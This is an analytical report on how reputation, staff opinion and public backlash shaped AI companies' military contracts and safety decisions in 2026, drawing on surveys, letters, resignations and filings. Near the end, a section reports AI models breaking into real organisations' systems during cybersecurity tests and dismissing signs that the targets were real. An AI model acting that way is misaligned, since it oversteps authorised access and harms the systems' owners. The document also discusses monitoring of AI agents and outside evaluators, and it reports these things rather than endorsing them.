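Researchers could measure the effect of a company's conduct with a choice experiment. They would show developers pairs of imaginary coding tools and ask which they would use, varying each feature at random. One pair might look like this:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks completed | 80% | 83% |
| Price per month | $100 | $80 |
| Harmless requests refused | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 |
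| Company's policy | Refuses to allow mass domestic surveillance | Allows all lawful government uses |

In the real market, Anthropic's policy always comes with Anthropic's models, so nobody can tell which of them a customer is paying for. Random variation separates the effects of the two, because some developers would see the stricter policy attached to the better tool and others would see it attached to the worse one. Refusals have a separate row so that developers' reactions to a company's principles can be distinguished from their irritation with its product.

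The answers would also show how much the policy is worth to developers in dollars. If an extra $10 a month lowers a tool's advantage by 0.1 and the stricter policy raises it by 0.2, the average developer values the policy at $20 a month.

Such a study needn't be enormous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55%, at the usual 5% level of significance, researchers need this many choices with the policy and the same number without it:

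(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

If each developer made ten choices, the study would need a little over 300 developers, or somewhat more because one person's choices tend to be similar. Detecting the rise from 4.7% to 5.7% would take about 8,000 choices on each side, so the researchers should mostly offer tools of similar quality.

Survey participants don't have to pay for the tool they choose, which could exaggerate the effect of ethics on their choice. The researchers could reduce this problem by giving some participants a real subscription to the tool they picked, and letting them keep the difference in price if they chose the cheaper one. They should also survey the managers who buy software for large companies, since many developers use whatever their employer provides.

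Half of the participants could see the companies' real names without any description of their policies. Developers may value a ban on mass surveillance without knowing which company has one, so comparing the two halves would show whether they credit Anthropic for its limits in practice.

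## How AI specialists and company staff react to military work

OpenAI had about 900 million weekly users when the boycott of ChatGPT took off, so losing a million of them would have done it far less harm than losing a few dozen of the people who design its models. Few people can do that work, and competitors are keen to hire them. They may also know things customers don't, such as how a model behaves in testing, so their complaints are harder to dismiss. A reputation for caution could therefore help an AI company more in recruiting staff than in winning customers.

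### Project Maven

The best-known staff revolt over military AI was at Google in 2018. Google had an 18-month contract with the Pentagon for Project Maven, which began in 2017 to develop software that recognises objects in images. The software analysed drone footage as part of choosing targets. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, saying that "Google should not be in the business of war". *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports that staff also staged a walkout and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published its AI Principles, including the promise about weapons that it withdrew in 2025.

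Microsoft faced a similar protest that year from some employees who wanted it to drop its bid for JEDI, a project to provide the Pentagon with cloud computing. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, replied that the company should support the people who defend the country, and that working with the Pentagon would give Microsoft a say in how the military uses new technology. Microsoft kept bidding and won the contract in October 2019. Staff protests can influence a company, but managers can still go ahead if they are willing to put up with them.

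### What specialists say in surveys

The Maven letter showed that thousands of Google employees objected, but it didn't show how common their view was among specialists. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They emailed 3,030 people in September and October 2019, and 524 answered at least part of the survey.

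Each researcher rated how far five randomly chosen organisations could be trusted to shape advanced AI in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Researchers working in the United States gave the American military an average of 0.73. The American public had given it 1.56 on a similar question in 2018, making it one of the institutions people trusted most. In the researcher survey, which predates Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Google itself and Microsoft were all trusted more than Facebook or the Chinese companies.

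Zhang and colleagues also asked whether respondents supported or opposed other researchers in their country working on military projects. The table shows the average answers on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to +2 (strongly support).

| Military project | Average | Strongly opposed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58 |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20 |
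| Logistics | +0.5 | 6 |

Respondents answered the surveillance question without being told whom the agencies would be watching, so the results probably understate opposition to monitoring a country's own citizens. Elsewhere in the survey, researchers ranked preventing mass surveillance among the five most important problems for governments and technology companies to manage.

Among researchers who opposed lethal autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid working on them if their own organisation took on such a project, and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. That 42% amounts to 31% of all the researchers. But the survey counted resigning and threatening to resign together, and threatening to resign is much easier than resigning. Academics were also more likely to reply than researchers in industry, and they are less likely to face the choice. On the real case of Project Maven,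 59% supported Google's decision to leave and 9% opposed it.

Aiken and colleagues at CSET asked about Pentagon work in general and got more favorable answers. Between March and May 2020 they emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American AI companies, and 160 replied. Of those who gave an opinion on working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, 38% felt positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. Only 7% felt extremely negative.

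The answers depended heavily on the project. In an experiment within the survey, each person read about one imaginary contract that their employer might bid for. When the contract was to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on it. When it was to improve American soldiers' effectiveness in battle with augmented-reality headsets, 42% were willing. Only 21 people read the first description and 19 the second, so the margin of error on the 44-point gap is large:

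1.96 × √(0.86 × 0.14 / 21 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 19) = 0.27

The real gap could be between about 17 and 71 points, but chance is very unlikely to explain all of it. A headset is also very different from a weapon that picks its own targets. If fewer than half of specialists would work on a headset, many of them object to military work that Anthropic's two limits would allow.

Because 96% of the people invited didn't reply, the survey could easily have missed people with strong views in either direction. Aiken and colleagues removed the references to defence and national security from some invitations, which made no discernible difference to the response rate. That is mildly reassuring, though it doesn't show that the people who replied think like those who didn't.

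RAND, a research organisation, found a similar pattern in a larger survey of 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021. It recruited them from large technology companies, defence contractors and the graduates of leading computer science departments. According to CSET, which compared the two surveys, most were comfortable with a wide range of military uses, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. RAND's response rate was even lower, at 1.1%.

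### Why executives sound more relaxed

Executives at AI firms viewed the Pentagon much more favorably. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, a doctoral thesis in law (Bowne, 2023), surveyed business decision-makers at 111 American firms. Of these, 64.5% agreed or strongly agreed that their company trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically, and fewer than one in ten disagreed. A somewhat smaller share, 53.6%, agreed or strongly agreed that their company was comfortable with the Pentagon using its product for lethal purposes.

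Paperwork and cost bothered these firms more than ethics did. About 61% agreed or strongly agreed that a Pentagon contract costs more to carry out than a commercial one. In 15 follow-up interviews, the executives talked most about intellectual property, because the Pentagon's standard terms can give it broad rights over software it helped pay for. Ethics rarely came up as a reason to avoid the Pentagon. Only 9% of firms agreed even somewhat that a Pentagon contract would harm their image.

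Bowne concluded that the Google protesters did not represent the industry's views. His survey is poor evidence for that, because he surveyed only executives and asked them to speak for their companies. The protesters were employees, who can disagree with their own executives about the Pentagon.

The firms were also unusually close to the military. About 77% had already carried out a Pentagon contract, and a quarter earned at least 70% of their revenue from the Pentagon. Firms that had rejected defence work on principle would have had little reason to answer a 73-item questionnaire about defence contracts. Aiken and colleagues found that people whose employers had done Pentagon work felt more positive about it, so the responses from this sample are probably more positive too.

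Bowne was serving in the armed forces and found most of his participants on LinkedIn, where they could look up his background. He acknowledged that the firms had volunteered and that the results might not apply to others. The results are also old, since he was already writing about his interviewees in February 2021. The thesis helps explain why firms that are open to defence work still find it hard to do, but it is much less useful for predicting how researchers at OpenAI or Google would react to a contract in 2026.

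### Specialists who want to do defence work

Many specialists, not just executives, see good reasons to work with the Pentagon. When Aiken and colleagues asked for the most convincing reason, about 65% of those who answered mentioned doing good, most often for their country. One wrote of "helping protect my country and its citizens". About 40% mentioned research and funding, such as access to military drones or to data that nobody else has, and some gave both reasons. When given a list of benefits, respondents most often chose interesting problems, and just under half chose the chance to influence the Pentagon.

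Influence is the strongest of these reasons for someone who worries about how the military will use AI. If careful engineers stay away, the Pentagon will hire less careful ones, and nobody on the project will point out when a model is too unreliable for the job. Anthropic made a similar choice when it became a defence supplier. But an engineer inside a project may have little influence, and may not learn how the military uses the finished product.

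Others see military work as a response to foreign threats. Nearly 90% of the engineers in RAND's survey thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against aggression, and more than three-quarters saw Russia and China as serious threats, according to Executive Gov (2022). Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, argued in 2020 that people who send soldiers into danger have a duty to give them what they need. One of Bowne's executives said that "nobody is a fan of war", but that if there is going to be one, the United States should have the best forces.

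None of this requires opposing Anthropic's limits, because an engineer can want American soldiers to have excellent AI and still think a person should decide whom it kills.

### The 2026 letters and the court filing

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon led staff to act on these attitudes, mostly at Anthropic's competitors. In late February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". It asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people autonomously without human oversight (quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). Anthropic had refused the same two uses.

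Reported signature counts vary widely because the letter was growing quickly. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 on 27 February. A blog post, *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), counted 666 the next day, 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 on 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* gave the highest figure, nearly a thousand. Most signatures came from Google, but it is many times larger than OpenAI, so the 93 were probably a bigger share of OpenAI's staff.

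The letter had a mixed result at OpenAI. The company announced its Pentagon agreement while people were still signing, but its leaders could claim that the limits in the contract gave staff what they had asked for.

More than 100 AI employees at Google also wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits on Gemini, according to The Decoder. Dean had already spoken up for Anthropic's position. He later signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind*.

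Shortly after Anthropic sued the government, staff from OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed an amicus brief (a document giving a court the views of outsiders) in support of Anthropic. People rarely support their employer's competitor in court, particularly when the competitor's loss could bring their employer more business, so the brief is better evidence of conviction than praise from Anthropic's own employees would be. But it doesn't prove that everyone who signed agreed with Anthropic's limits. Someone could think the Pentagon should buy from whomever it likes and still object to it punishing a company that says no, especially if their own company might be punished next.

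### Who left

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned on 7 March over the company's Pentagon deal. More departures have been publicly reported at Google, most of them after it signed its own agreement in April allowing the Pentagon to use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent that agreement. He wrote a proposal for limits and oversight in government contracts, asked for Dean's backing over lunch, and finally messaged the chief executive. By Turner's account, senior managers insisted that Google would not give in, nobody evaluated the proposal, and Google then quietly signed. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* that Turner resigned because the deal lacked safeguards against "killer robots" and mass surveillance.

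Collins (2026) reported for TechRadar that a Google director left in June, complaining that management had "lost its moral compass". In October the BBC spoke to several people who had recently resigned from DeepMind or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

One of those who left that month, the research engineer Sofia Liguori, objected to much more than the two uses Anthropic had refused. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she could no longer work for a company that was going to help kill people, and she objected to Google's contracts with both Israel and the Pentagon. In her resignation letter, she called the race to deploy AI agents in today's society "a terrible idea".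 Anthropic sells AI agents and had itself supplied the Pentagon, so a resignation like hers is not an endorsement of Anthropic.

Few departures have been publicly reported, although 31% of researchers told Zhang and colleagues that they would resign or threaten to. The survey question was about an organisation that decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, whereas Google agreed to supply a general-purpose model. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal said that models like Gemini are still too slow and too large to run on something like a drone. An employee could strongly oppose lethal autonomous weapons and reasonably decide that this contract was not yet a reason to resign. Some people also find it easier to say they would resign than to give up a salary.

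### Why Google held firm this time

Google gave up Maven after a few months of protest in 2018, but in 2026 it told staff that it "proudly" works with the military and would continue. Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the 2026 deal when news of it leaked, and about a thousand had signed by early May, roughly a third as many as in 2018.

Current and former employees told Nolan that this is partly because staff have less bargaining power. Technology companies have been cutting jobs, and some managers hope that AI will replace engineers. That should affect the top AI researchers, who are still hard to replace, less than the thousands of other employees who made the Maven letter so large. Organising has also become harder. A former employee who resigned over Maven said that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

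Staff also can't object to contracts they don't know about. The DeepMind researcher said that Google never clearly told employees it was negotiating with the Pentagon or had signed a contract, and that many still did not know. This may be common, since only 17% of the specialists in CSET's survey said they always knew who was funding their projects. Specialists don't necessarily know more than customers about who is buying the technology, even though they understand it better.

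Secrecy may help explain why Google's deal drew a weaker reaction than OpenAI's, even though it appears to contain weaker limits. Under the agreement, Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But legal experts told Nolan these words do not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said Google must also adjust its safety filters if they block something lawful that the government wants to do. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, so the comparison could change.

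Google could also hold firm more easily because many of its competitors did military work too. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). In 2018 a Google employee who disliked military work could move to many technology companies that did none, but by May 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms like Google's. Of the leading American AI companies, Anthropic was the obvious alternative for someone who objected only to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

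That should give Anthropic an advantage in hiring. Amodei says many recruits joined because of the company's reputation for responsible practice, but he has an interest in saying so, and they may also have wanted the pay or the chance to work on the best models. Resignations show only part of the effect, because a researcher who dislikes Google's contract may never apply there. Some specialists in CSET's survey said concerns about the Pentagon had already affected where they chose to work. To measure how much this matters in 2026, somebody would have to compare how often candidates turned down Google, OpenAI and Anthropic before and after the Pentagon deals, and ask them why.

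## How reputation changes what AI companies do

OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement on a Friday night in February 2026, and by Monday it had published new wording. AI companies rarely change course so quickly or publicly. Outside opinion altered this decision more clearly than any other they made in 2026.

### OpenAI rewrites its contract

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted on Monday 2 March that the company should not have rushed to announce its deal with the Pentagon. He said OpenAI had been trying to calm the conflict, "but I think it just looked opportunistic and sloppy" (O'Brien, *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation*). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to adjust the contract after a widespread backlash over surveillance, but had not yet formally signed the new language.

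OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the agreement's wording before and after it was amended. The original ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left open how much constraint would make monitoring acceptable. It also didn't mention data the government buys. American agencies have bought phone location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it much easier to combine such records into a picture of somebody's life. The amendment bans deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, explicitly including the use of purchased personal data. OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use its services without a new agreement.

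This was an improvement on the point that had caused the most anger. The Pentagon could still use the models for all other lawful purposes, and the clause on weapons stayed the same. That clause stops the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon directive it cites requires such weapons to be tested but does not ban them. OpenAI relies instead on a technical barrier. It supplies its models only through the cloud, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. This argument is convincing for a missile that loses contact with its base, but less so for a drone that keeps a data link.

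Critics doubted the new surveillance language too. It forbids "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so an analyst who gathers thousands of Americans' records while looking for a foreign agent's contacts might not break it. It also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which could mean either that the law supports the ban or that the ban covers only what the law already forbids. According to The Intercept (2026), OpenAI's muddled messaging that week raised more questions about how far the company would go to please the government. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown believed the update fixed the problem, but added that people's safety should not depend on "trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies" (quoted in TechRadar).

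Duffy objected in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that OpenAI can only end the contract if the Pentagon breaches it. Anthropic had also assumed it was free to walk away, but the government tried to cut it off from every military contractor. OpenAI has one advantage over Anthropic, which is that it runs its own filters on the Pentagon's use of its models and involves staff with security clearances. It says this lets it check for itself whether the Pentagon respects the limits. But a filter that detects a request about an American can't easily establish whether the surveillance was deliberate.

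The timing of OpenAI's amendment and Altman's apology suggest that concern for its reputation prompted the change. OpenAI presented the amendment as a clarification of principles the Pentagon already shared, but in that case it could have used the clearer language on Friday. Altman was facing angry staff as well as angry users, though, and nobody can say which group mattered more. The Pentagon also had little reason to refuse a promise not to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, since it had said it had no interest in doing so. The backlash led to no comparable concession on weapons.

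### Two reversals that cost little

OpenAI had made a bigger change two years earlier with much less trouble. In January 2024 it removed "military and warfare" from its prohibited uses but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. The company said that some national security work, such as cybersecurity, fitted its mission. In February 2025 Google dropped its promises not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. By that summer both companies had Pentagon contracts.

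If either company lost public support over its reversal, the loss was too small to see. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in late 2023 and more than 900 million when the Pentagon dispute broke out. Gemini gained more net trust than any other leading AI brand in the year from April 2025. Both might have done better without the reversals, but there is no sign of that in the figures. The main harm to Google came later, in 2026, when staff wrote letters and resigned after it had signed a contract they could object to.

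The March backlash was different because people could see two companies make opposite choices on the same day. The government had just punished Anthropic for refusing, OpenAI had taken its place, and anyone who disliked this could switch to a free app. When a company deletes a line from a policy page, people have no such comparison to make, and few of them read those pages. Reputation therefore seems to restrain a company better during a public crisis than when it gradually drops its commitments.

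Anthropic has benefited from this as well. SaferAI, an organisation that grades companies' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, when the company replaced some numerical safety thresholds with looser descriptions. It cut the score again, to 1.7, a year later. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic's valuation kept climbing despite the lower scores. The company raised $30 billion in February 2026, the same month it dropped its pledge to pause.

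### What the refusal cost Anthropic, and what it gained

The lost contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter, which is about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The Pentagon did follow through on replacing Claude. By mid-June it said it had moved two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026).

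Losing other customers could cost Anthropic far more. Duffy wrote within days of the ban that several defence contractors had begun switching to other AI suppliers. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes a similar scope for the restrictions that survived in September. But a contractor with both military and civilian work may find it simpler to use one model for everything, in which case Anthropic would lose the civilian work too.

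The uncertainty also affected companies that build on Claude. The design software maker Figma, which uses Claude in products it sells to federal agencies, warned investors that the designation could hurt those sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). A company in that position has a reason to add a second AI supplier even if it admires Anthropic.

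Some evidence suggests that contractors didn't abandon Claude at once. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic Claude users stay the course at Defense Department* counts job advertisements on ClearanceJobs, a site for people with security clearances. In the first quarter of 2026, 88 advertisements mentioned Anthropic or related skills, almost as many as the 89 in all of 2025. This evidence is limited because the ban came at the end of February, two months into the quarter. Of the 88 advertisements, 61 also mentioned OpenAI, so many of these employers could have dropped Claude without having to adopt another provider from scratch.

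Anthropic told a court that the government's retaliation could cost it billions of dollars, as MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says* reports. A company asking a judge for urgent help has to show serious harm, which gives it a reason to choose a high estimate. The figure is still plausible for a company of Anthropic's size, because it could lose that much if only a few large customers delayed or cancelled.

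Anthropic's gains include the people who tried Claude after the ban and a better standing with some of the engineers it hopes to hire. Semafor reported in June that most of the company's fights with the White House had strengthened its safety-first reputation among these engineers. The refusal also won praise from unexpected supporters, including the libertarian Cato Institute, where Jennifer Huddleston called it "applaudable" for a company to stand up to the government.

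Consumers could not have added much revenue directly. Even if the dispute brought in a million extra subscribers at $20 a month, which is probably generous, they would pay $60 million a quarter. That is more than twice what the Pentagon contract was worth over the same period, but only 0.35% of third-quarter revenue. Any large gain would have to come from businesses, which had the strongest reasons to worry about the designation.

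### Why $17 billion does not settle it

Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*, reports that the company took in 12 times as much as in the same quarter of 2025, and more in those three months than in the first half of the year. It is tempting to conclude that defying the Pentagon paid. But the financial effect of the refusal is a difference between two numbers, and nobody has seen the second one:

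effect = actual revenue − revenue without the refusal

Anthropic's published accounts don't show whether the refusal gained or lost it money, because they don't show what it would have earned otherwise. The refusal gained it $1 billion if it would have earned $16 billion that quarter, but cost it $2 billion if it would have earned $19 billion. Its twelvefold growth therefore doesn't rule out a loss of billions from the dispute.

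Anthropic was already growing quickly before the dispute. Quartz reported that the company was on pace for $9 billion in annual revenue at the end of 2025 and $20 billion by early March. (Quartz calls this almost doubling, but it is more than doubling.) Customers gained in the few days since the ban could hardly account for that increase. Quartz attributed the company's success to its push to win over software engineers, whose employers pay far more than people using a chatbot at home.

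Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed to about 47% in the third quarter, from about 144% in the second, and the company went back to making an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a period when Anthropic's models did worse against its rivals', including customers' dislike of several Opus releases, worries about how long Fable retains data, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. He may be wrong about the details, but hardly anyone blamed the slowdown on the refusal in February. By the same reasoning, the refusal deserves little credit for the earlier boom.

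### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to describe these risks formally when it prepared to sell shares. On 26 October, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before their first public share sale. PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) noted that the filing came weeks after Amodei had published an essay arguing for slower development of the most advanced models. More than a quarter of the filing's 335 pages concern risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

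Anthropic told investors that government measures such as the ban and designation of February and March, and the June export restrictions that led it to withdraw Fable 5, could seriously damage its reputation with customers, partners and employees, however they ended. The company also wrote, about the ban and designation, that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

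Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that the company warned its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay a purchase, decide against it or insist on extra protection in their contracts. The company also listed Amodei's personal reputation as a risk. Anthropic therefore treats the dispute as a commercial danger, even though it won much public sympathy. A bank choosing an AI supplier may agree with what Amodei wrote about surveillance and still worry that the government could suddenly cut off its access to the product.

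Investors have reason to read risk warnings with some care, because lawyers include them partly to protect the company. Shareholders find it harder to sue over a risk that was disclosed, so a company has little to lose by listing a remote one. The warnings about Fable and the Pentagon deserve more weight than most because both events had already happened.

Observers disagreed about how frank the filing was. Nolan thought the warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" was highly unusual. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. Nolan was comparing the filing with other companies' prospectuses, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere. A company with a reputation for caution has to satisfy both investors and safety researchers, and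 a sentence that reassures the researchers may put off investors.

Shareholders have limited power over how cautious Anthropic is. The company is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally balance their financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. Investors who dislike the company's caution can sell their shares, but they can't vote its leaders out, nor can investors force the leaders to be cautious.

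### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that a careful company can improve the whole industry by competing, in what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic adopts a safety practice, and customers, recruits or journalists reward it. Rivals then copy the practice to avoid looking worse. Anthropic no longer stands out and has to find something new, but everyone's standards have risen. The argument depends on outsiders noticing the practice and on the reward outweighing the drawbacks of adopting it.

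Published safety policies are the usual example. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar framework in May 2024. The order fits Amodei's argument, but governments were also pressing companies to publish such policies. Before its AI summit in November 2023, Britain asked leading companies to publish theirs. At another summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The other companies probably had Anthropic's policy as a model to adapt and the summits as a deadline.

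AI companies can copy the exceptions in a rival's safety policy as well as its standards. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it loosen its rules if a rival does, much like a clause in Anthropic's policy. If every company has such a clause, the least careful one can lead all the others to loosen their rules.

The Pentagon deals show both tendencies. OpenAI said its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". It listed three forbidden uses to Anthropic's two, adding high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI would not have made that comparison unless it thought people cared which company was stricter. It also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. But Google signed in April on terms that appear weaker, and Anthropic, which held out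 for the firmest limits, lost its place.

A government buyer can reverse the usual incentive by penalising companies that limit how their AI is used. In January Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow any lawful use, so a company with stricter terms risked exclusion from the whole defence market. As a single buyer, the Pentagon can demand the same terms from every supplier at once, whereas customers who value limits are spread across millions of accounts, and most of them choose on quality and price.

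But governments can push companies towards caution too. In June the Trump administration, which had attacked Anthropic for restricting its models too much, imposed export restrictions because it feared people could get around the safeguards on Fable. On 1 September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic had similarly limited access to Mythos in April. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example or its own safety policy, or trying to avoid a shutdown like Fable's.

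Financial pressure limits how far any AI company can go on safety. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. He reads the filing as an admission that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own research. With commitments this large, a company can afford a safety practice that costs a few million dollars a year much more easily than one that delays its best product, so cheap practices are the most likely to spread.

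Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, objected for a different reason to crediting Anthropic with leadership. "He caused this mess," she said of Amodei, in an interview O'Brien reports. She thinks language models make too many mistakes to be used in weapons, and that Anthropic's exaggerated claims helped persuade the government otherwise. She blamed the Pentagon equally, for dismissing people who could have advised it better. If she is right, Anthropic helped start the race it then tried to slow. Anthropic can answer that its support for intelligence analysis never implied that Claude was ready to choose targets alone, and that it said so when it mattered.

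Staff may spread caution between companies more effectively than customers do. On 28 July, Anthropic joined more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies in asking the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" AI development. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) took this as a sign that Anthropic's main concern was increasingly common inside its rivals. Anthropic risked little by joining, because the petition asked for something that would bind every company. Support from employees of companies that had not made caution their brand was more significant.

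### Admitting the break-ins

The companies' behaviour in the second half of 2026 is a better test of what reputation can do, because a careful image became harder to maintain. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the tests as simulations, but somebody had mistakenly given them live internet access. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and dismissed signs that the targets were real.

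Concern for its reputation could have pushed Anthropic either to disclose the break-ins or to hide them. Disclosure was bound to embarrass a company that markets itself as careful, and an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* warned that failures by AI agents could damage the trust of business customers. But getting caught in a cover-up would have been worse, and the owners of the systems might have found the intrusions themselves or an employee might have leaked them.

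That reasoning also applies to companies without a safety brand. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins in August and September, and OpenAI disclosed one too. Since all four companies disclosed break-ins, Anthropic's safety positioning can't be the main reason it did so, though it may have affected how much detail Anthropic gave.

Regulation does not explain the timing well either. The European Commission gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August, three days after Anthropic's first disclosure, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers tests of this kind. The regulators seem to have reacted to the disclosures. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain their models, and on 4 December Bloomberg reported that it was planning formal investigations of both. The most likely reason for the admissions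 is fear of exposure, a form of reputational pressure. But if regulators investigate only the companies that report their failures, other companies will have less reason to report theirs, unless the law punishes silence more severely.

### Letting evaluators in

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. About a month later, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, including METR, would work inside the company. They can publish independently, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

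Political pressure probably explains why both Anthropic and OpenAI acted that autumn, while competition between them may help explain the terms. Anthropic went first, and OpenAI matched it within weeks. But METR and another group, Redwood Research, had already spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. And on 29 September both companies had signed the accord with President Trump that called for outside evaluators. The accord had no legal force, but neither company would have wanted to be the first to ignore it.

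Outside evaluators had already made a practical difference at OpenAI. METR reported in October that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, when METR's test began. OpenAI has since said that it monitors every such run for its most capable models. METR needed access and the freedom to publish its findings, but it did not need to persuade the public. Publication would have made it embarrassing for OpenAI to leave the gap open.

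### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic's decision on 30 November to postpone training by at least six weeks is harder to explain by competition. Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing a month earlier that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The delay went further. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse, which could directly cost it sales.

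No law required either step, and Amodei said that no particular incident had led to the delay, though there was plenty of alarm inside the company. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reported that an Anthropic researcher had quit earlier in the autumn, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague had put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. Six days before the announcement, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models.

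Alarm among the staff explains the six-week delay better than public criticism does. Criticism may also have contributed, since *The MisAnthropic Statement* had appeared only 12 days earlier, but a six-week delay was unlikely to satisfy people who accused the company of gambling with everyone's safety for profit. Staff alarm is itself tied to reputation, because a company that recruits people by promising caution has to worry about what they will do if they stop believing the promise. The founders' voting control also made the decision easier, since no shareholder could overrule them.

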